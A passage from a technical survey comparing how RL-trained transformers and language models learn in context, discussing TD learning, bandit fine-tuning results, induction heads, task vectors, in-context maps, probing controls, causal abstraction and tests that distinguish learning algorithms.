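The regression results suggest why different data would lead to different strategies. To minimise squared error, a network should average the answers that each possible $w$ would give, weighted by how probable that $w$ is after seeing the examples. If training only ever uses $K$ weight vectors, the best prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(w_k\mid\text{examples})\;w_k\cdot x$$

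A network can compute this by storing all $K$ vectors and using the examples to identify which one applies. If every training sequence instead has a fresh $w$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the noise is Gaussian, the same average is exactly ridge regression. The network then has no list of vectors to store and must calculate the answer from the examples. The two networks would have the same architecture and loss, but only the one trained on fresh vectors could learn a new task.

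Shen and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found switches of this kind. Raventós and colleagues reported an abrupt change in the learned algorithm as the training tasks became more diverse. Chan and colleagues (2022) linked in-context learning to burstiness, the tendency of an item that has just appeared to appear again soon. Text is bursty; a rare surname may occur ten times in one news story, so a model gains a lot by looking back at how the story used it.

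*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the switches by treating a network's predictions as a mixture of two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises to the whole distribution they came from. Which strategy dominates depends on a trade-off between how well each predicts the data and how complex it is. The theory closely predicts a network's outputs without using its weights, so it does not identify the circuits behind either strategy.

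Some evidence also comes from inside networks. The dice-predicting transformers of Yan and colleagues represented familiar and new dice differently, and could learn new dice only after sufficiently varied training. Gao and Gao's small networks developed a gate on their lookup only when the training data sometimes made the lookup useless.

These results make it likely that a language model uses several mechanisms. Some tasks, such as translation, recur constantly in text, so a model can store them. Other information is new in each document, and the model must read it from its context. A network trained on mazes where the goal moves from task to task has to rely on its context.

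### Training a language model on bandits

The most direct way to test the effect of training is to train the same language model in several ways. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Greedy Wins*, using Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits. At each turn, the prompt gave the number of pulls and the average reward for every arm, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing.

For supervised training, the model imitated worked calculations of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard exploration algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward $\bar r_a$ and picks the arm with the highest total:

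$$\bar r_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of pulls so far, $N_a$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. The other models learned by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards: the bandit's own payoff, a less noisy score based on the chosen arm's true average, or a point for every choice that matched UCB's.

These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model over 300 pulls, on new bandits of the kind used in training. The greedy arm is the one with the highest average reward so far, and "abandoned" means the model never chose the best arm again after pull 150.

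| | Average reward | Chose best arm | Chose greedy arm | Abandoned best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Supervised | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| RL, bandit payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| RL, true average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| RL, matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

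Every kind of training raised the average reward and made the model greedier. It also made the model more likely to stop choosing the best arm, although the differences between training methods are small. Each figure comes from 64 runs, so 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three.

The model rewarded for matching UCB learned an inexact version of it. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula with $\ln(N_a+1)$ in place of $\ln t$. For an arm pulled once, with $C = 0.5$, UCB's bonus grows from 0.99 at pull 50 to 1.19 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. With the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.42, so one unlucky pull can rule out the arm permanently.

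Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for imitating UCB. Late in a run, UCB almost always picks the greedy arm, so a model can get most of that reward by being greedy. The supervised model followed UCB more faithfully, but after training on bandits with rewards of only 0 or 1, it made arithmetic errors when rewards were negative.

The experiment shows that training changes a language model's decision rule, but its evidence comes from the model's choices and written reasoning, not from its circuits. The prompt supplied every arm's average reward, so the model did not have to retrieve past rewards or estimate values from them. A bandit also has only one state, so there was no later state's value to bootstrap from. The results give some support to the opposite view as well, because training by imitation and training by reward produced nearly the same degree of greediness.

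### Whether different training can lead to the same steps

Defenders of a common account can cite cases where different training led to the same algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' 30-layer networks, training on observed returns produced the same TD weights as training with TD.

The regression and value-prediction networks are also more similar than they appear. If the discount is zero, the update Wang and colleagues found in their transformer is gradient descent on a linear regression problem, with the state's features as the input and the reward as the answer. The first step, from $w_0=0$, is the one von Oswald and colleagues found in their regression network. A defender could therefore say that both kinds of training produced the same method, repeated correction of a linear prediction, and that the task determines only the target of the correction.

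Wang and colleagues emphasise that TD with a non-zero discount still differs from true gradient descent because it bootstraps. The larger difficulty for a shared account is that both networks are small, use linear attention and were trained only on synthetic tasks, so their similarity does not show that pretraining on text produces the same mechanism.

Xie and colleagues proved that TD weights minimise a pretraining loss, but this does not fill this gap. That loss is zero whenever the network's output satisfies the TD equations, and language models are not pretrained with such a loss.

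The better reply is that many language models no longer train only on text. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used deep Q-learning to train Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in which Gao and Gao traced a lookup circuit, to output a value for each action. Its input was a history of actions, observations and rewards, and each task lasted for a random number of episodes. They trained small matrices added to the model and left its original weights unchanged. The resulting model is both a language model and a meta-trained RL transformer.

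On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the model reached 0.70 on bandits with three arms, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. It reached 0.67 on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must find a goal and avoid holes. In both cases a task lasted 30 episodes on average. Shorter tasks gave lower scores on the bandits:

| Average episodes per task | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
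|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if tasks recur, but the fall in the model's score is not evidence of a different mechanism. Thompson sampling follows the same rule in every row, and its score also falls sharply, because information is of little use if the task is about to change. However, the model's lead over Thompson sampling at three episodes suggests that training had adapted the model's strategy to short tasks.

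The effect of the loss depended on the task. When training gave no credit for rewards in later episodes, the model still explored on the simpler bandit tasks and scored about as well as before. On Frozen Lake, which needs longer exploration, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41.

Later reinforcement learning also preserves some of a model's earlier structure, including many of the value coordinates that Xu and colleagues found. If it preserves attention heads too, a language model trained on rewards could reuse the lookup it learned from text, with rewards determining which past actions it copies. It could also develop new value updates. Chen and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts measured only their models' behavior, so their results fit either possibility.

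## Whether the same components appear in both kinds of model

If RL transformers and language models learn in context by the same steps, a component known from one should often appear in the other and serve the same function. Researchers understand three components well enough to look for them: induction heads, task vectors, and the maps that some models build of an environment shown in their context. Only the maps have clearly been found in both kinds of model, and they seem to serve a different function in each.

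### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, could help an agent that returns to a square it has visited. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues built this matching pattern into a transformer with 20 million parameters, which they trained by algorithm distillation. In one or two layers, a fixed rule replaces the usual comparison of queries and keys. The rule finds earlier places in the history where the last few steps also occurred and spreads attention evenly over them. Training still determines what the layer does with the information from those places.

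Two steps match if they have the same state or, in a stricter version, if they also have the same previous action and reward. Camera images of one place are rarely identical, so for 3D environments the researchers trained another network to compress each image into a 4-by-4 grid of codes. Two images match only if all 16 codes are the same.

With the layer, the network needed less training data. In Key-to-Door, the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door. After training on 100 goals, the transformer with the layer came close to the best possible return on new goals, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same data did not. Zisman and colleagues report using 27 times less data than Laskin and colleagues for similar performance (7.5 million steps instead of 204.8 million), but Laskin and colleagues may not have needed all their data. In a direct comparison, the transformer with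 the layer did about as well with 128 training goals as the ordinary one did with 512.

Training also became less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories, a random search needed just over 20 tries to find the best model with the layer and more than 400 without it. With only 10 training goals, neither version generalised.

The gain came from the matching, not the extra parameters. In the 3D version of Dark Room, models with a working layer scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Shuffling the positions that the layer attended to lowered the score to 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 without the layer. Matching a single step worked about as well as matching up to three.

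These results do not show that ordinary RL transformers develop induction heads. A built-in component might help because training would otherwise have produced it slowly, or never. Zisman and colleagues favour the first explanation, but did not look for induction heads in the ordinary transformer. With the right settings and enough data, that transformer also solved both grid tasks, and it may or may not have used induction heads to do so.

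There is little evidence from networks without a built-in layer. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) examines a decision transformer, which learns to imitate recorded play. When its agent turned a corner, several attention heads attended to earlier turning actions. This evidence comes from attention patterns alone, with no ablation to show that the agent's behaviour depended on these heads. Nobody seems to have published a causal test for induction heads in a meta-trained RL transformer that had to develop them itself.

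The tree-maze network of Fang and Rajan is the closest match in function to an induction circuit. Its last layer finds context tokens that contain the current state and reads an action from them. It can do this without the previous-token head that an induction circuit needs, because each context token already holds a state, an action and the next state, so a single head can match the state and read the rest.

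Zisman and colleagues put an action and its result in the token after the state, so a network trained on their input would need something like the two-head circuit. Whether an RL transformer develops induction heads may therefore depend on how researchers format its input. A network without these heads could still learn by retrieval.

### Task vectors

In language models, inserting a task vector or function vector can reproduce most of the effect of examples in the prompt. For instance, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel raised accuracy on prompts without examples to as much as 86% by adding scaled function vectors.

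In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether small transformers develop task vectors without pretraining on text. Their main task was linear regression, with a new weight vector $w$ in each prompt. They took the hidden state at an answer token and inserted it at a placeholder token in a prompt that contained only a new input. In a three-layer network, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The vector therefore carried much of the information about $w$, although the network did better when given the examples themselves.

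This worked only under some conditions. The researchers found no usable vector when the training prompts had a separator between each input and its answer, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. The vector also became weaker in deeper networks, and inserting it into eight-layer networks gave results hardly better than guessing. Those networks could still learn from examples, so they probably spread the task information over several layers or positions.

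Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised errors made with the inserted vector alone. Eight-layer networks trained this way did nearly as well with the vector as with examples, provided the vector came from a middle or late layer. On one task, these networks also performed better when the rule changed partway through the prompt.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* treats the appearance of task vectors in small transformers as a sign that these vectors are a general property of attention-based networks. The eight-layer networks are evidence against this, because they learned in context without a usable task vector.

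None of these networks learned from rewards. To test an RL transformer directly, researchers could take a hidden state from a run in which the agent has found the goal, insert it into a run whose history covers the same maze but contains no reward, and see whether the agent heads for the goal. Nobody appears to have published this test for decision transformers or meta-trained agents.

The test might give different results in Fang and Rajan's two networks. In an open grid, two coordinates are enough to specify the goal, and one vector could easily hold both. In the tree mazes, the network needs the tagged tokens for its current state, so a vector taken from one state might not be much use in another.

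Researchers do steer robots with inserted vectors, but these vectors contain a different kind of information. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes vectors built from a robot policy's activations during successful and failed attempts at a task, and *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline. Such a vector represents the difference between doing a task well and doing it badly, not a task the policy has just learned from its context.

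*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a steering method that makes language-model agents explore more. The method changes how an agent makes decisions but gives it no information about where the reward is.

### Maps built from a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4-by-4 grid. They showed Llama-3.1-8B the words visited on a random walk across the grid and measured how much probability it assigned to valid next words. The task resembles the graph task in which Demircan and colleagues found successor-like features in a larger Llama model.

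For each word, they averaged the residual stream over its recent occurrences, then projected the 16 averages onto their two main directions of variation, known as principal components. With enough context, the averages in the later layers formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions.

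Similar maps appeared in four other Llama and Gemma models, and *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports one in the middle and late layers of Gemma-2-27B. When the words were days of the week arranged in a scrambled ring, Llama still learned to follow the new order, although the usual weekly order stayed in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

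Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Every word in a random walk is a neighbour of the one before, so a model can succeed by copying a word that followed the current word earlier. Park and colleagues had argued against copying because Llama's accuracy did not follow the curve expected from perfect recall after one or two sightings. But a real copying circuit may be less than perfect. Arditi tested the idea by removing attention heads:

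| Heads removed | Accuracy | Map |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Clear grid |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without its induction heads, Llama kept the map but lost most of its accuracy, so the map is not enough to produce good predictions.

Arditi also suggests where the map comes from. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. After averaging over many visits, the vector for "apple" therefore contains a little of each neighbour. To check whether this could produce a map, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

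$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. One such step was enough to produce a clear grid. But this step does not explain why Llama's map appears only late in the prompt, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

### Whether language models use the map

Two experiments suggest that the map has some effect on predictions. Park and colleagues shifted the current word's activation along three principal components to the average position of another word. In the grid, Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing three dimensions that contained most of the map reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random dimensions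 had no effect.

However, both results are compatible with copying, because a word's position on the map also identifies the word. Shifting "apple" to the position of "bird" may make later layers look up what followed "bird", and removing the map may make the current word harder to identify.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the graph operate in parallel. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found the grid and the ring in separate principal components of Llama's activations. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced one blended map. This is not certain, because principal components are orthogonal by construction, and mixing each word with two sets of neighbours might also produce two separate patterns. The normalised energy for the ring also rose slightly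 with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should fall as a map becomes clearer.

The steering experiment is more convincing. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the last position of ring prompts moved the predictions about 45% of the way from the ring to the grid, while adding random or shuffled directions had almost no effect. Llama therefore seems to represent which graph applies, but it could do this without using distances on a map.

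A better test is a task that copying alone cannot solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares down". They tested three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2. The best accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40%, and the models did poorly on most other versions of the task. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule but could not reliably apply it to the map they had formed from the walk.

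Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better, and a model that reasons in writing could also solve the task by reconstructing the grid in words.

### How the maps differ from those of maze-trained agents

Fang and Rajan cite Park and colleagues' result in Llama as a parallel to the map in their maze network, and both maps become clearer as the history grows. The behavioural evidence that the model uses its map is stronger for the maze network, because copying earlier moves cannot explain its shortcuts through unvisited squares. But Fang and Rajan did not alter the map to see whether the agent's actions changed, so the causal evidence is weaker than in Llama.

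The two kinds of map also use coordinates differently. Ransome found that the dimensions containing Llama's map were very similar across runs when the same words were in the same places, but barely related when the words were rearranged. Fang and Rajan's grid network, by contrast, represents the same square similarly in different tasks.

The training tasks probably explain this difference. Every task for the grid network used the same 5-by-5 layout, so the network could learn one set of coordinates that its later layers always read the same way. Llama's later layers would have to read different coordinates in every prompt, which may be why its maps are of so little use for other tasks. The map was also coarser in the tree mazes, whose shape varied during training. It matched across tasks best near the root and the leaves.

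### The two kinds of model side by side

In both kinds of model, context tokens can hold information from more than one step or example. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B, the representations of later examples include information from earlier ones, especially the one just before. Causal interventions showed that some of this information is about the task itself. The path tags in Fang and Rajan's tree network combine information from several steps.

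The table separates RL transformers by training task and language models by prompt type because the evidence differs so much across these categories. The value-prediction column describes small networks whose learned weights match a construction that implements TD learning.

| | RL: value prediction | RL: mazes | Language models: labelled examples | Language models: rewards in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
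| Stored at context tokens | TD errors or value estimates, depending on the type of attention | Positions and goal angles in grids; path tags in trees | The class of each text, next to its label | Untested |
| What reads it | The query token and other context tokens, in every layer | The query token, in layer 2 for grids and layer 3 for trees | Reader heads at the end of the prompt | Some heads attend according to reward; their effect is untested |
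| Estimates refined across layers | Yes, with one TD update per layer | Tags become easier to decode; repeated correction is untested | No second correction step found | Untested |
| Value causally used | Yes, each update depends on the previous estimates | Untested; probes found reliable values only near the reward in trees | Not applicable, as there are no rewards | Removing TD-like features worsens choices or predictions; use of value estimates is untested |

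## Which observations can tell one learning algorithm from another

Two models can reach the same answer with different algorithms, so researchers need tests where the algorithms give different answers. An example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes TD learning from averaging observed returns, but not from retrieval.

### Eight episodes and two answers

An agent has seen eight episodes, and the discount is 1. One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and then ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after one step, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

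B earned a reward of 1 on six of eight visits, so both methods give it the value 3/4. They disagree about A. Only one episode visited A, and its return was 0, so averaging returns gives A the value 0. Batch TD repeats its updates on the same episodes until the estimates stop changing. This happens only when the average TD error in each state is zero, which requires

$$V(A)=0+V(B)=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

Averaging fits the observed returns as closely as possible. Batch TD gives the value that would be correct if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities, meaning that A always led to B and B gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time.

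A researcher could use this difference to test a network. Suppose the episode through A ends with B's reward of 1 instead of 0, and one of the six rewarded episodes ends with 0 instead of 1. Batch TD still gives A the value 3/4 because the history contains the same nine steps, but averaging now gives A the value 1.

However, a network could also pass this test by retrieving twice. It would first find the step that starts in A and copy its reward, 0, and its next state, B. It would then attend equally to the eight steps that start in B and average their rewards. Adding the two results gives 0 + 3/4 without the network ever revising an estimate.

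The number of layers may not distinguish these methods either. If each state in the softmax TD network from *Beyond Linear Attention* attends only to steps that start in that state, one layer sets B's estimate to 3/4 and the next sets A's to 3/4. The double lookup also takes two layers.

### Changing an estimate inside the network

The methods should respond differently if a researcher lowers B's estimate from 0.75 to 0.25 after the first layer. A network that looks up B's rewards directly has no such estimate to read, so A's value should not change. A TD network should give A a value of 0.25 in the next layer.

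A third kind of network might average B's rewards once, store the result and later copy it to A. Its estimate for A would also fall to 0.25, but it would have no way to correct the mistake. A TD network compares B's estimate with the rewards again in every layer, so it would repair B first and then A:

| Method | A after layer 2 | B after layer 2 | A after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lookups | 0.75 | No estimate | 0.75 |
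| One stored average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeated TD updates | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These numbers assume that each update corrects the whole error. With step size $\alpha$ and discount $\gamma$, changing B's estimate by $\Delta$ should change A's estimate by $\alpha\gamma\Delta$ one layer later. The researcher should test increases and decreases of several sizes, because general damage to the network is unlikely to produce effects of the right size and sign every time.

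The right place to intervene depends on the network. The softmax TD network keeps a separate copy of B's estimate in the token for the step from A to B, so the researcher would have to change that copy too. The linear network that Wang and colleagues trained has TD errors instead of value estimates at its context tokens. In the earlier two-state example, raising the error at B's token by 0.2 should raise the error at A's token by 0.09 in the next layer.

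Nobody appears to have published this test for a language model or for an RL transformer trained to choose actions.

### Why a decodable value is weak evidence

Before changing an estimate, a researcher has to find it, usually with a probe. But as in the maze experiments, the probe may calculate a value that the network never computes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the representation it reads. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

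They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

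*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the use of a control task as that baseline. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label, which makes the control task a poor match for the real one.

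For a maze network, a similar control would assign a random number to each combination of the agent's square and the goal's square. If a probe predicted these numbers as well as it predicted values, its success with values would not be evidence that the network represents them. The control would not have detected the problem in Fang and Rajan's grids, where apparent values may reflect straight-line distance, because the network does seem to represent that distance.

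### What causal abstraction adds

Causal abstraction tests whether a quantity in the network plays the role that a proposed algorithm gives it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small graph of variables and proposes a map from the network's activations to those variables. An interchange intervention patches activations in the network and makes the matching swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

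In the eight-episode example, the second input could be a history in which only two of eight visits to B earned a reward. Moving B's estimate from that history into the original one should change A's value from 3/4 to 1/4. If the network's output changes in the same way, the researcher has found something that acts as B's estimate, which a probe alone cannot show.

The result still depends on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can match any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden layers keep enough information to tell all inputs apart. A complex enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself.

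The problem appears with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, although they could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but the test can then miss quantities that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow. A researcher can at least apply the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and discount the match if the copy does equally well.

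Activation patching also depends on assumptions that papers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) lists several, including that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. If the patch does activate one, the changed output shows what the network can do with the inserted activation rather than what it normally does.

Removing a component gives weaker evidence about what it represents than inserting a meaningful value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. Their activations were nearly constant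 across questions, so they supported the correct answers without representing any particular city.

The ablations of TD-like features in Llama also set activations to zero. A useful further control would insert the feature's value from another step of the task with a different TD error, and test whether Llama's choice changes as Q-learning predicts.

### Whether there is only one correct explanation

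Even if an algorithm passes these tests, another might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to let them enumerate the possible explanations. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found both in the network, with 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' variables and groups of neurons. When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each.

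As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number but did not eliminate the ambiguity. Looking for the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either.

They discuss whether this matters. Several explanations may serve equally well if they only have to predict and control a network's behaviour. But the dispute over in-context learning is about which steps a network carries out, so predicting its behaviour would not settle the dispute. They suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying causally why an explanation leaves out some components.

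Later papers have mostly extended this result to larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The copied tokens ranged from rare to common in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked on the other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance.

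To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a mapping stored in the network's weights. In the six networks that used different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in structure and function. A comparison of TD learning and retrieval needs a similar check on networks whose algorithms are known.

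However, different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extracted circuits under many combinations of reasonable analytic choices and reported that the alternative circuits functioned differently.

Yavuz also studied questions that require two facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in and what that country's capital is. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about only the country could make Qwen3-1.7B answer the two-fact question with "France" instead of "Paris". Such interventions changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. In 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own.

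Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. This is another reason to test for a specific predicted change, such as A's value falling to 1/4, and not just for worse performance.

Researchers may also be able to compare two models without first identifying their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the behaviour. They then measure whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. Their score is near 1 if the two models can't be told apart this way, and near 0 if they always can.

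They calibrated the method on transformers with six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the "John and Mary" task, where earlier research had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, the average score was 0.13 between the two model families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

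Nobody appears to have applied this method to both an RL transformer and a language model. Researchers would first need to find a task that both models can do, and to understand each circuit well enough to know which components they could safely alter.

### Histories on which the candidates disagree

Behavioural tests can at least rule out algorithms that make different choices. Wu and colleagues designed one by searching for histories on which candidate algorithms disagree. In their task, an agent must identify one of four hidden targets. It can call any of six tools, which return noisy clues at a cost, or answer and end the episode. The reward for a correct answer shrinks as the total cost of the calls grows.

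The candidate algorithms update their beliefs in the same way but use different decision rules. Bayes dynamic programming (Bayes DP) plans over all the remaining calls and is optimal. Knowledge gradient acts as if the next call were the last. A third rule chooses the call that reduces uncertainty most for its cost, and an open-loop rule fixes the whole sequence of calls before seeing any result. The researchers later added a rule that plans two calls ahead.

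From 200,000 random tasks, they selected 4,096 histories on which at least two of the original candidates differed clearly. They fixed this set before testing any trained model. The distance between two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ is then

$$d(\pi,\mu)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_i),\,\mu(\cdot\mid h_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of history $h_i$, and the weights sum to 1. TV here means total variation, the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy's choices into the other's.

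Suppose every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart, and the trained model is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. By the triangle inequality, the model is at least $\Delta-\varepsilon$ from every other candidate. The nearest candidate is therefore unique if

$$\Delta>2\varepsilon$$

If each measured distance may be wrong by up to $\zeta$, the condition becomes $\Delta>2\varepsilon+2\zeta$.

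Wu and colleagues trained transformers with an outcome reward and with two process rewards. The one-step process reward scored each action by the immediate progress it seemed to make, with no credit for later progress. The outcome-preserving process reward also scored every step, but its extra rewards did not change which actions were best overall. For comparison, they trained another model to imitate Bayes DP directly. The average distances were:

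| Training | Bayes DP | Two calls ahead | Knowledge gradient | Uncertainty | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Imitating Bayes DP | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

The outcome reward produced behaviour closest to Bayes DP, and the one-step process reward produced behaviour closest to knowledge gradient. Rewarding every step alone did not cause the difference, since the outcome-preserving reward also rewarded every step. On 1,024 histories where the two rules clearly favoured different actions, the model trained on the outcome reward matched Bayes DP 88.7% of the time. The model trained on the one-step process reward matched Bayes DP 11.4% of the time and knowledge gradient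 86.5%.

The chosen histories do not guarantee that the identification condition holds, because the researchers selected each history for its largest disagreement between candidates, while the condition depends on the closest pair of candidates over the whole set of histories. The table's distances imply that Bayes DP and planning two calls ahead are between 0.057 and 0.093 apart. The condition requires a distance of more than 0.086 for the outcome-trained model, so it may or may not hold.

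Another test raised the agent's remaining calls from two to four while keeping the evidence the same. Action probabilities shifted by 0.204 for Bayes DP, by 0.187 for the outcome-trained model, and by only 0.021 for the model trained on one-step rewards, as expected of a model that ignores later calls. This is good evidence about the decision rule because the theory predicted the size of the change.

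Probes would not have revealed the difference, because they recovered the agent's beliefs about the target from both models with similar accuracy (normalised errors of 0.021 and 0.024). The models apparently contained similar information but used it differently.

The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on written versions of the task. After outcome training, the model's distance was 0.131 from Bayes DP and 0.191 from knowledge gradient. After one-step training, the distances were 0.268 and 0.114. Rewording the prompts did not change which rule was nearest.

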